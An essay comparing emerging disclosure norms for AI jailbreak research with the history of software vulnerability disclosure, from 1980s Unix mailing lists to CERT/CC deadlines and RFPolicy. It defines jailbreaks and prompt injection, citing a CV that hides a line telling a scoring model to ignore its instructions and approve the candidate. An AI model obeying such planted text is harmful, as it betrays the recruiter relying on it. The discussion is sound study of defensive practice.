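# Disclosure norms among AI jailbreak researchers, compared with the history of software vulnerability disclosure

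## What disclosure norms are and who has to follow them

Disclosure norms are informal rules about whom to tell, when, and in how much detail after finding a flaw in somebody else's system. Software security researchers have argued about these rules since the late 1980s, and best practice in their field is now coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. People who break the safeguards of AI models face the same decisions with much less guidance. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compared the two fields and found that reporting of AI harms was largely ad hoc.

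A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program can keep it secret, sell it, tell the company that makes the program, or publish it. Selling can be awkward. In 2007, according to *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, the researcher Charlie Miller described selling an attack on a common Linux program for $50,000 with no way of knowing whether the price was fair. An acquaintance of Miller's lost a sale because the program's maker fixed the flaw during negotiations. By 2013 brokers were matching finders with government and corporate buyers, typically for 15 percent of the sale price.

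CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has relayed reports of flaws to software companies since 1988. Its *Disclosure Choices* reduces the decision to two questions: what to do after learning of a flaw, and "who else needs to know what, and when". Researchers have given three classic answers.

### Three positions on disclosure

Under non-disclosure, those who know of the flaw keep quiet, sometimes because they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal what it covers. Vendors, the companies that make software, may want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. Some finders hope that attackers will never learn of a flaw that nobody mentions, and anyone who plans to use the flaw or sell it to an attacker also needs secrecy. The program's users bear the risk because they cannot guard against a flaw they have not heard of. Silence protects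 them only until somebody else finds the same flaw, which does happen. It is hard to say how often secrecy keeps a flaw from attackers because, as CERT/CC points out, there is little data on undisclosed flaws.

In a milder and very common version, the finder reports the flaw privately and the vendor decides whether to tell the public. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a blog post from the disclosure project disclose.io, calls this "discretionary" disclosure and notes that most bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reports of flaws, still require it. If the vendor does nothing, the flaw can remain unfixed without the public knowing.

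Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. This usually includes an exploit, the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw, and some finders do not warn the vendor at all. Users learn about the risk and can demand a fix or switch products, and other researchers can check the finding. But attackers can read the same details, so users are in more danger until a fix arrives. In 2002, David Litchfield demonstrated an exploit for database software at the Black Hat security conference. He later realised that someone may have used his code as a template for Slammer, a self-spreading program that infected 75,000 machines within minutes, and came to think that publishing sample code might sometimes do more harm than good. Some finders compromise by describing the flaw but holding back the exploit, so that users can take precautions while attackers have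 to work out the rest.

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report and is supposed to end in publication. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) describe the usual process in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*. The finder assesses how serious the flaw is and contacts the vendor over a trusted channel, either directly or through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor works on a remedy, and after some time the flaw becomes public, usually with the remedy available. Until then, all parties observe an embargo, meaning they agree not to publish.

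The vendor gains time to fix the flaw, and users learn about it when they can do something about it. But users are still at risk during the embargo without knowing it, and the finder depends on the vendor to act. Many finders therefore announce a date, commonly 90 days after the report, on which they will publish whether or not a fix is ready.

This practice used to be called "responsible disclosure". Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in 2010 because "responsible" was subjective, and researchers who preferred full disclosure understandably disliked the implication that they were irresponsible. CERT/CC's parent institute used the newer name in its 2017 manual, Householder, Wassermann and colleagues' *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, but some AI organisations still say "responsible disclosure".

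### Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. For example, Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, was a mistake in OpenSSL, a code library that encrypts web traffic. It let anyone read the memory of machines that ran the library. Programmers could find the faulty code, correct it and release a new version. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public catalogue of such flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

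A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Phone owners earlier used the word for removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone. An AI model's safeguards include training that makes it refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the person using the model. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and a transferable one also works on models other than the one it was found on.

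Jailbroken models can give dangerous instructions. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report drawing on an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes a researcher who worked with staff of Carnegie Mellon's CERT and found seven jailbreaks in large language models. The models gave recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant.

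A jailbreak is not obviously a vulnerability in the CVE sense. A jailbroken model stays online, need not leak anyone's data, and may do exactly what its user asks. The jailbreak bypasses a restriction on what the model will produce. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's aim, and for generative AI it added enabling misuse to the older aims of disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Cattell and colleagues proposed a new term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design.

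The choice of word matters in practice because a rule written for vulnerabilities may not cover jailbreaks. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. It handles universal jailbreaks much as a security researcher handles a software flaw, generally telling the model's developer first and generally delaying publication by no more than 60 days. It does the same for safeguard weaknesses tied to grave dangers such as biological or cyber attack. Most other problems, from flattery of users to hate speech, count as "behavioral flaws", and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. This classification is somewhat awkward because Transluce defines a security vulnerability as having a specific, feasible technical fix, and it is doubtful that every universal jailbreak has one.

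People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained. Prompt injection here means planting instructions in material that a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may obey because it has no firm boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text.

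The recruiter is the victim of that attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any victims are probably people who have never used the model. Prompt injection is therefore closer to an ordinary software vulnerability, because it affects a product with a maker and users to protect. It is harder to repair, though, and David C thinks it may never be possible to eliminate it fully. The terms overlap, because NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the main user adds instructions that compete with those of the application's designer, as some jailbreaks do.

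### When a practice becomes a norm

Many people report flaws to the maker before they publish, but a common practice is not necessarily a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of tooth brushing. Nearly everyone brushes in the morning, but they would do so whether or not their neighbours did. In one influential account, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm because they believe both that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed.

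Norms are enforced informally. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, lists praise, status and reputation as rewards, and shaming, ridicule and ostracism as punishments. A contract, unlike a norm, spells out who owes what to whom. Her example is the workplace, where the fear of blacklisting or gossip usually influences behavior more than the formal contract does.

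Two disputes from 2008 show that security researchers had norms in this sense. In the first, three MIT students planned a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON on weaknesses in the Boston transit authority's tickets, and the authority obtained a restraining order. Some in the field doubted that the students had behaved properly, because they had tried to reach the authority only about two weeks before the conference, and software vendors customarily got at least a month. Others blamed the authority for suing instead of asking for more time. In the second dispute, Dan Kaminsky kept a major flaw in the internet's address system secret while vendors prepared a fix, and some colleagues criticised him for not publishing immediately. Researchers disagreed about what the rule was, but they assumed there was one and that a researcher could be at fault for breaking it.

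Norms of this kind are also conditional. Bicchieri argues that "nobody else does it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm but a poor one for breaking a moral norm. Disclosure norms resemble social norms in this respect. Researchers stay silent during an embargo because they expect the vendor to use the time to fix the flaw, and when vendors ignored reports, researchers took their findings to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Transluce has made the condition explicit, stating that it may give no advance notice to developers who have a record of retaliating against good-faith researchers, or who lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, which is a promise to protect such researchers.

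Governments have turned part of the software security norm into law. Cattell and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to run coordinated disclosure programmes, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on software manufacturers. These duties fall on the company that receives the report. Finders are still bound mostly by norms, plus any contracts they have signed.

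### Who finds jailbreaks

People can jailbreak a model without passing an exam or joining a profession, so those who do it answer to very different audiences.

Hobbyists work out of curiosity or for standing among their peers. Usually their only agreement with the developer is the product's terms of service, and the developer's disapproval matters little to them if their friends admire a published jailbreak. Academics need to publish, and their readers want enough detail to reproduce the result. Academics also have employers and reviewers who can ask awkward questions about harm. Writing about software research, Chen and van der Ham-de Vos observe that some universities have adopted policies on how their staff should report flaws.

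Security firms bring their disclosure customs from software security to AI jailbreak research. Publishing a striking finding advertises a firm's skill, but its clients expect discretion. These firms sell red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and they often have a duty to keep work for clients confidential.

Contracted evaluators test models by arrangement with the developer and may see systems or information that outsiders cannot. Their contracts can conflict with disclosure norms. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish and implement a disclosure policy, but Transluce warns in its policy that a binding NDA may prevent it from following that policy. In that case, it promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as the NDA allows.

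Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for the state. Their first duty is to a government, and governments have sometimes wanted flaws left unrepaired. The United States, for example, uses a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide case by case whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it for use against adversaries.

A single finding can involve several of these groups, and they may disagree about who should hear about it first. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, changed the consequences of publishing a jailbreak for all of them.

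### Timeline

The entries on software up to 2014 mostly follow Duo's chronology.

| Date | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | Locks | A treatise by the locksmith Alfred Hobbs defends open discussion of weak locks |
| 1988 | Software | The Morris worm infects several thousand computers |
| November 1988 | Software | CERT/CC opens in response to the worm |
| 1989 | Software | Security specialists discuss new flaws on Zardoz, a closed mailing list |
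| 1999 | Software | The MITRE Corporation develops the CVE catalogue |
| 1999 | Software | The Nomad Mobile Research Center sets out a policy with up to a month's notice for vendors |
| 2000 | Software | A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy writes RFPolicy, which gives vendors five working days to reply |
| 2001 | Software | The FBI arrests the programmer Dmitry Sklyarov over software that unlocks Adobe e-books |
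| July 2002 | Software | Len Rose starts the Full Disclosure mailing list |
| 2005 | Software | Cisco takes legal action over Mike Lynn's talk on its routers |
| 2007 | Software | The first Pwn2Own contest offers prizes for new exploits |
| July 2008 | Software | Vendors release simultaneous fixes for Kaminsky's flaw |
| 2009 | Software | Miller and two colleagues launch the slogan "No More Free Bugs" |
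| 2010 | Software | Microsoft adopts the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" |
| 2014 | Software | The standard ISO/IEC 29147 tells vendors how to receive reports |
| 2014 | Software | Google forms Project Zero to hunt for flaws in any company's software |
| August 2017 | Software | CERT/CC's parent institute publishes its guide to coordinated disclosure |
| 2022 | AI | The term "prompt injection" enters use |
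| 2023 | AI | OpenAI's bug bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure |
| 2024 | AI | Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure |
| March 2025 | AI | NIST publishes definitions of jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| July 2026 | AI | A researcher and CERT staff describe seven jailbreaks, two of which work on Anthropic's Claude |
| August 2026 | AI | Transluce adopts its 60-day policy for universal jailbreaks |
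| December 2026 | AI | iGuRu.gr relays the researcher's complaint that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked "resolved" still worked |

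## How ignored reports led security researchers to publish everything

In 1984, administrators of Unix, an operating system common on networked university and company computers, expected anyone who found a security flaw to keep it off public forums. Ten years later, 2,000 people subscribed to a mailing list for discussing such flaws in detail, including how to exploit them. Defenders of the change often complained that private reports led to no action.

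### Closed lists before 1993

In *deceptive mail* (November 1984), Stephen Hartley apologised to readers of Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups, for describing a security bug there. A reader had complained that people were already exploiting the bug about two hours after the description reached a local machine. The reader said Hartley should have announced that a bug report existed and sent it only to people who wrote from "root", the account that controls a Unix machine.

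This procedure favoured people with good contacts. *unix security*, a Usenet post from December 1984, complained that "those in the know" had protected their own machines while everyone else depended on word of mouth, and proposed a closed mailing list for administrators. By January 1985 about 120 people had applied to join such a list, according to McElhaney's *security mail list*, and the organisers checked each applicant with the root user of the applicant's machine. The list later went quiet and reopened after the Morris worm of November 1988. Under the rules in Burt's *How to join the Secure Unix Security Mailing List* (1988), the application form went to the root account, so an ordinary user could not easily join unnoticed.

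Neil Gorsuch ran another closed list, usually called Zardoz. Gorsuch (1989) wrote in *Security mailing list* that one of its purposes was to warn administrators of serious dangers before they became common knowledge. Hackers wanted the same information, and copies of Zardoz postings circulated among them. Duo recounts that the more cautious list members only hinted at new flaws, while others thought the list was useful only if everyone posted full details.

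A closed list could warn administrators but could not make vendors fix their products. In September 1989, *sendmail/ftpd security-holes raise their ugly heads again* (Chambers, 1989) described a test in which a commercial workstation seemed to have two holes that had been notorious since the previous winter. Chambers wrote that vendors had a history of not welcoming such news, and that some had replied to earlier bug reports that a fix would make the system fail a compatibility test required by their licence. Chambers suggested that somebody should publicly post the details of such problems after a reasonable time, perhaps six months.

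Others in the discussion disagreed about the facts. O'Neill (1989) called the idea that vendors neglected reports "pure folklore" and described a mail flaw that the people involved had handled well. Chris Torek (1989) disputed Chambers's claim that people had documented the worm's best-known entry point, a hole in the Unix mail program sendmail, for years while nobody listened. Torek insisted that nobody had ever reported the hole to Berkeley, where programmers maintained sendmail. Yet in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, a Usenet discussion from 1988, one participant remembered hearing about it at least four years earlier from the researcher Matt Bishop. Bishop had written a paper on Unix flaws, judged it too dangerous to publish, and given copies to people who could fix some of them. If both recollections are right, careful people knew about the hole for at least four years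 without telling the programmers who maintained sendmail.

Torek agreed that vendors should have fixed the hole by 1989, but would not post the method because some had not. He called this a "bootstrap problem" because vendors would not fix flaws without pressure, and finders were under pressure not to disclose flaws until they were fixed.

### CERT/CC and the sendmail flaws of 1993

CERT/CC, then usually called CERT, gave finders a central place to send reports. It passed each report to the vendors concerned, generally kept it private until they had a fix, and then issued an advisory listing the affected systems and where administrators could get the patch. CERT left out how the flaw worked so that attackers could not learn from the advisory.

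The lack of detail also made the advisories hard to use. Administrators whose version of a program was not listed could not tell whether they were at risk. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained of advisories that amounted to saying a program had a problem and nobody should have access to it. With the details, an administrator could test for the flaw and perhaps repair it instead of removing the program in a panic. CERT/CC did have a heavy workload, with 14 people to handle an average of seven new incidents a day, by one Bugtraq subscriber's count.

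The arrangement broke down over advisory CA-93:15. CERT's *SunOS and Solaris vulnerabilities* (1993), sent on 21 October, covered three flaws in Sun Microsystems' operating systems, including one in sendmail, and directed readers to Sun's patches. The next day, Stikvoort (1993) of the Dutch response team CERT-NL forwarded the advisory and warned that attackers were already exploiting the sendmail flaw.

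Two weeks later, on 4 November, CERT/CC replaced the sendmail part. The problem could affect every system that ran sendmail, and no vendor had a patch known to fix it fully. CERT/CC was warning the public before a fix was ready, contrary to its usual practice, but little was still secret. CIAC's *UNIX sendmail Vulnerabilities* (1993), issued the same day by the US Energy Department's response team, warned that people had openly discussed the details on a mailing list and a Usenet group. At least one automated attack tool was circulating widely.

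CIAC had no vendor patch to offer administrators, so it gave them three options. They could restrict the commands sendmail could run, stop it from running any, or replace their vendor's version with a free one from Eric Allman, the program's original author. Allman's latest release fixed all the known flaws, although CIAC cautioned that switching might take considerable work. CERT's *Sendmail Vulnerability*, dated 7 January 1994, listed patches from some vendors, but others were still pending more than two months after the first advisory. CERT/CC said it had given the details to all its vendor contacts.

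Subscribers to Bugtraq, the mailing list that Scott Chasin founded that November, drew opposite lessons. One, after an attempted break-in through a sendmail hole, argued that nobody should discuss details of such holes in public until vendors had patched or replaced the software. McDonald (1994) replied that the list existed because other forums would not discuss details and CERT/CC had ignored reports. Corey, who seems to have meant the same group of flaws, recalled that people had long known about the hole, and that the program's maintainers updated it "very quickly" once somebody posted instructions on Usenet.

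The dates fit Corey's account but do not prove it. Attackers were using the flaw by 22 October and CERT/CC was already working with vendors, so the fixes might have come without the public instructions. The episode is better evidence that secrecy had stopped protecting anyone, since attackers had a tool and the advisory that many administrators had did not explain the problem.

Others complained about delay. In February 1994 CERT/CC warned that intruders were recording logins on Sun machines. Barry Shein, who ran an internet provider, objected that he had described the method to CERT/CC seven months earlier. Hawkinson (1994), of the New York provider Panix, added that Panix had suffered such an attack in October and announced it publicly against CERT/CC's recommendation. Many administrators then wrote that they had been attacked too. Karl Denninger (1994), who ran a provider in Chicago, was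 angry that CERT/CC had held on to a report of his for over a week, which is very short by current standards. He vowed to post every security problem publicly before notifying CERT/CC. Even Denninger, though, intended to share attack code only with administrators he had vetted and to give Usenet a filtered version.

### Bugtraq

Chasin started Bugtraq on 5 November 1993, the day after the second sendmail advisory. The timing may be a coincidence, but the reason for the list was dissatisfaction with CERT/CC. Its charter asked members to explain Unix security holes thoroughly, including how to exploit and fix them. Members could publish a flaw whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Anybody could subscribe, and the archive was public. The charter also said that the list was not for breaking into systems. When Chasin (1994) restated the charter to 2,000 members in October 1994, in *FROM THE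 MODERATOR*, he added that passwords, credit card numbers and copyrighted source code were off limits.

*From subversives to CEOs* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) describes how people at NASA and the research organisation MITRE posted to Bugtraq alongside hackers with addresses such as dis.org. In the first archived post, the hacker Peter Shipley discussed a recent CERT/CC advisory, and a University of Florida mathematician thanked him for providing the information "without a bunch of legal noise". Vendors' employees also posted. The archive's index (Bugtraq, 1993) lists 34 messages from the first week, including one by Brad Powell of Sun. By February 2000 the list had over 40,000 subscribers.

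Members did not agree on how much to publish. In November 1994 the British hacker group 8lgm began withholding exploits from some of its advisories, in at least one case until vendors had patches. In *full disclosure*, der Mouse (1994) complained that this made one advisory useless for testing a free version of Unix that might have the same flaw. A few days later, *disclosure list announcement* (Hartman, 1994) reported a straw poll of 25 readers. Seven wanted full disclosure in timed stages, three supported it without mentioning conditions, three wanted everything published except trivially easy exploits, and two opposed full disclosure. The poll was tiny, but it suggests that many people on the best-known full disclosure list were willing to give vendors some time.

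In 1995, 8lgm tried doing so with Sun. It announced another sendmail flaw in May and sent the exploit to CERT/CC, which passed it to Sun. On 1 June a British administrator signing as andy (1995) complained on Bugtraq about "Sun's lack of urgency", having heard that somebody in Sun's security department was refusing to give the exploit to the engineer responsible for sendmail. In August Strickland (1995), of 8lgm, told the list that the group had needed several long discussions with Sun, mostly to convince the company that the problem existed. 8lgm had then promised not to publish the exploit until Sun's patch was available. Kealey (1995) thought such a promise had no place on a full disclosure list, especially since the flaw affected other vendors' systems.

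### What publication changed for vendors

A vendor that acted on a private report had to pay engineers to find the fault, test a patch and distribute it, and had to admit to customers that its product was unsafe. If it ignored the report, it usually lost nothing, because any break-ins harmed its customers, who could not blame it for ignoring a flaw they did not know about. Vendors therefore had a reason to ignore reports even when they bore the finder no ill will.

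Once a finder published a flaw, both customers and attackers knew about it. Each week without a patch could bring break-ins, complaints and bad press, all of which customers could now trace to the vendor. Ignoring the report therefore often hurt the vendor more than fixing the flaw. Sometimes the possibility of publication was enough to put pressure on a vendor. Sun knew that 8lgm could release its exploit at any time, so it had a reason to keep talking.

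bukys (1997), in *SNI-18 pre-discovered in June 1994*, gives an example of what could happen without publicity. This administrator at the University of Rochester had privately told Sun and CERT/CC in May 1994 about a flaw in a program that answers mail while its user is on holiday. The report caused some activity among vendors, whose newer releases had already removed the fault. But the administrator believed that Sun had never patched its older system, SunOS 4, and in September 1997 other researchers found and published the same flaw. For more than three years, users of the older system had a known hole and no warning.

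Jeremy Rauch, a founder of SecurityFocus, which bought Bugtraq in 1999, used this possibility of rediscovery to defend full disclosure. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, he argued that attackers often have an exploit for months or years before anyone tells the vendor, and that exploits also tend to surface between the report and the patch. He gave no figures for either claim. His argument is strongest for flaws that attackers already know about, because publishing one they do not know about creates a new danger.

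### SATAN, L0pht and Microsoft

In 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote a paper advising administrators to improve their security by trying to break into their own sites. They also announced a free program for this purpose, which they released in 1995 as SATAN. It scanned networked computers for known weaknesses and reported what it found.

SATAN put pressure on vendors without needing to reveal new flaws. *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a flyingpenguin blog post on the history of disclosure, argues that this pressure came from letting anyone produce a fresh report on their own network for free, since a vendor could hardly dispute what its customers had seen for themselves. Hewlett-Packard issued a notice to its customers before the program was released. A reader of the blog objected that SATAN only automated checks for flaws CERT/CC had already made public. That may be true, but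 it fits the argument, because far more people could now check whether their vendor had dealt with those flaws.

The best-known campaign of the later 1990s was against Microsoft. Hackers told Goerzen and Coleman in interviews that the company had been "stonewalling" as reports of flaws in Windows NT accumulated. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled copies of users' passwords. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw and advised customers to protect their administrator accounts.

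That summer Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's critics, including Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, of the Boston hacker group L0pht. Another guest, Yobie Benjamin, called the dinner a good first effort, but Zatko thought the Microsoft employees had come only because they had to. A couple of weeks later L0pht sent Bugtraq and other lists its "Windows NT rantings", which included insults, technical details and a new version of L0phtCrack, the group's program for recovering Windows passwords. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, later released Back Orifice, which let an attacker easily take control of a Windows machine.

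By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired people from the hacker world to help run its security work. Goerzen and Coleman credit years of public criticism from hackers. That criticism was probably a large part of the reason, but two destructive worms, Code Red and Nimda, had struck Microsoft's systems in 2001, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the criticism.

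### The case against publishing exploits

Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, was among the most persistent critics on Bugtraq. Spafford (1994) pointed out that a patch arriving after a disclosure did not prove that the disclosure had caused it, and that a handful of examples could not settle the question. He agreed that vendors could do better, some of them much better, but he thought overwork and mistakes explained more of their delays than bad intent did. He accused many list members of preferring "extortion" to constructive encouragement. As some evidence of harm, he reported that every exploit script he could recall seeing in the previous 18 months had come from Bugtraq, including all those his group had captured from "clumsy crackers".

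This was a serious point, because published exploits gave unskilled attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked. But it was one person's recollection, and skilled intruders were less likely to leave their tools behind for Spafford to find.

In another post, Spafford supported publishing details of a flaw after it was fixed, or after people had known about it for a long time. He offered to change his mind about immediate disclosure if somebody showed him that it did more good. Walmsley (1994), after reading some twenty posts of argument between Spafford and a fierce opponent, had trouble finding significant differences between their positions.

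Some critics were less conciliatory by 2000. That year the security engineer Marcus Ranum urged the Black Hat conference audience to keep flaws secret and stop writing attack tools, so that there would be fewer "script kiddies", people who break into systems with programs they could not have written. Ranum (2000) called himself a hard-liner on professional ethics and predicted that security professionals would eventually wage "unrestricted war on hackers" with the help of lawyers and police. A column in the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, treated full disclosure as one of the field's "cherished ideologies" under the heading "The Slaughter of the Innocents".

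Defenders of full disclosure answered that administrators needed the material. InfoWorld's column *anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, whose writers also wrote the security manual *Hacking Exposed*, reported that readers had used the book to persuade their managers to take security seriously. The columnists complained that a small faction of the industry had reversed its position within a year and now wanted to outlaw such information. Rauch acknowledged that published code could cause major damage, but noted that few machines had suffered after somebody released an exploit for Microsoft's web server, although millions were exposed. Code Red soon weakened that example when it attacked the same product in 2001 and, by Duo's figures, compromised 359,104 machines in under 14 hours.

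Some hackers also opposed disclosure. On the website anti.security.is, which appeared in 2001, they called on people to stop publishing exploits and flaws that were not yet public, because script kiddies used them to break into systems. The site's supporters also accused security companies of profiting from an "infosec war" by frightening customers into buying their products. The accusation had some basis, since publishing a frightening flaw helped a firm advertise the protection it sold, and L0pht itself had become part of a security company, @stake, around 2000. But the hackers had their own interest in secrecy, because an exploit loses its value to its holder once the flaw is public. Users also needed to know about the flaws, even if every firm published them for profit.

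### Was full disclosure the original norm?

A former member of L0pht later wrote that "in the beginning there was full disclosure" and that private notice to vendors came afterwards. The blog flyingpenguin disputes this, citing a US government notice from January 1990 that gave no details of a flaw in a Texas Instruments control system. It also quotes a vulnerability finder who, in December 1994, asked Bugtraq readers to be patient while fixes spread and wondered whether 8lgm's members were really reformed.

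The evidence from the 1980s supports flyingpenguin. In 1984 a reader rebuked Hartley for posting a bug, and Hartley apologised, so there was already a norm in Bicchieri's sense favouring private sharing, with disapproval for those who broke it. Some people did break it, and for hackers who came to security through Bugtraq in the 1990s, full disclosure may well have been the first custom they knew. But full disclosure as a general rule was a reaction to an older practice of secrecy.

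### The Full Disclosure list

Bugtraq became more restrictive. Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995 because of what he called a "ridiculous amount of noise", and moderators later used it to keep out stolen card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code. By 1999, according to Rauch, the list encouraged members to notify vendors before posting details.

In July 2002 Len Rose opened a new list called Full Disclosure. The announcement, dated 11 July, complained that Bugtraq had moved away from immediate and complete publication, and promised "unfettered, and unmoderated discussions". It came about a week before the press reported the sale of SecurityFocus, and Bugtraq with it, to the security company Symantec. The sale therefore cannot fully explain the new list, although some later accounts describe the list as a protest against it.

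Even people who found a flaw and wanted to warn the vendor first could have trouble doing so. In 1994 a Bugtraq subscriber had to ask the list where to report a security bug to Hewlett-Packard. In 2002 most of the vendors whose flaws appeared on Full Disclosure still had no established process for handling reports, and some had no email address for them. Many vendors were unhappy to see their flaws on the list, often with exploit code attached, but over the following years some began posting their own advisories there.

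## How publication deadlines became coordinated disclosure

Vendors whose flaws appeared on Bugtraq in 2000 often complained that they had been given no chance to respond, or that the finder had broken an "unwritten" rule about advance notice. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy then wrote a rule down. Over the next fifteen years, finders, vendors and coordinators argued about disclosure and moved towards a coordinated approach.

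### The first written deadlines

Rain Forest Puppy (2000) announced the policy in June in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, giving those complaints as the reason. Rain Forest Puppy would follow it in all future disclosures but did not require others to, and invited anyone to use or change it. After receiving some 400 suggestions, Rain Forest Puppy released a second version in October, describing it as "less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication".

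Under *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, a vendor had five working days to answer a report, and automatic replies did not count. After that, it had to send updates at least every five working days. If it stopped communicating, the finder could publish. The policy set no deadline for the fix, and a vendor that cooperated was supposed to get as much time as it reasonably needed.

Finders also had to look for the right address, help the vendor reproduce the problem, and consider waiting longer if the vendor gave good reasons. In return they could expect public credit and perhaps a free copy of the software. Rain Forest Puppy strongly discouraged payment or anything else that might look like extortion. If the vendor announced the flaw, the finder could publish it in full, because a partial warning would leave other researchers just as likely to find the flaw, and they might not wait.

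Rain Forest Puppy's policy had "full disclosure" in its title, but it began with a private report to the vendor. He reminded vendors that finders did not technically owe them any time, so the five days the policy gave them were a concession.

CERT/CC, which during the 1990s had generally kept reports private until vendors had a fix, made a bigger change in October 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that it would now publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch or workaround existed. It could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw, the threat was unusually serious or trivial, or the fix required changing an established technical standard. It would also tell vendors its plans, negotiate other dates where necessary and credit the finder. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*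 (2000) presented the policy as a possible end to more than a decade of fighting, although CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code.

Under RFPolicy, a vendor could delay a finder's publication for a long time by answering every email. But CERT/CC's 45-day deadline applied however well the vendor communicated, unless CERT/CC agreed to another date. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same limit and exceptions. CERT's guide to disclosure gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range.

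### Culp's essay and a failed standard

The worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda caused billions of dollars of damage within about a year. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, thought the people who published exploits shared the blame. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that every worm exploited flaws for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions. Some contained the published code, down to the file names.

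Culp then attacked the usual defences of publication. He argued that administrators did not need to know how a flaw worked to install a patch, any more than people need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. Publishing exploits had not frightened administrators into patching either, he said, since the worms spread even though vendors had released some of the relevant patches as much as a year earlier. He also warned that vendors might become less open, because they would have to find other ways to protect their customers if talking about flaws always led to attacks.

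Culp wanted finders to report flaws privately, work with the vendor until the patch was ready, and then publish what the flaw affected and how to fix it, without instructions for exploiting it. He said companies hiring security consultants should ask about their policy on "information anarchy", his term for publishing such instructions, and choose accordingly. He set no time limit for vendors to produce a patch.

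Culp's evidence about exploit code was strong, but it did not support waiting indefinitely for vendors. The patches already existed when the worms struck, so a longer embargo before the patch would not have stopped them. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, agreed with most of Culp's recommendations but noted that administrators sometimes used exploits for testing. A harsher editorial in the trade magazine eWeek, *Killing the Messenger*, accused Microsoft's security team of blaming others for its own mistakes and observed that the company had a security response centre but no "prevention center".

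Culp had promised that Microsoft would help build an industry consensus. In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The heads of security at Microsoft and Oracle had commented on it.

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) proposed time limits for almost every step. It required vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days. It recommended that they give a clear response within ten days, send updates every seven days, and try to fix the flaw within 30 days of the report. A vendor that could not fix the flaw in that time had to give specific reasons. After releasing a fix, the vendor could ask the finder for a grace period of up to 30 more days, withholding details useful to attackers while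 customers installed the patch.

Vendors also had to accept reports from people who were not customers, without demanding a support contract number, and to credit finders who had followed the process. Finders were expected to check that the flaw was real, send the vendor everything they knew, including any exploit code, and grant extensions to a vendor acting in good faith. If the vendor was unresponsive, they were to bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC and eventually announce the flaw with its help. Customers were supposed to install the patch during the grace period without first demanding a demonstration of the flaw. Patching this promptly would have helped against the worms of 2001.

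In *it's all about timing*, an August 2002 mailing list post, Christey called RFPolicy excellent and acknowledged that much of the draft came from it. RFPolicy was written for researchers, and the draft added matching duties for vendors.

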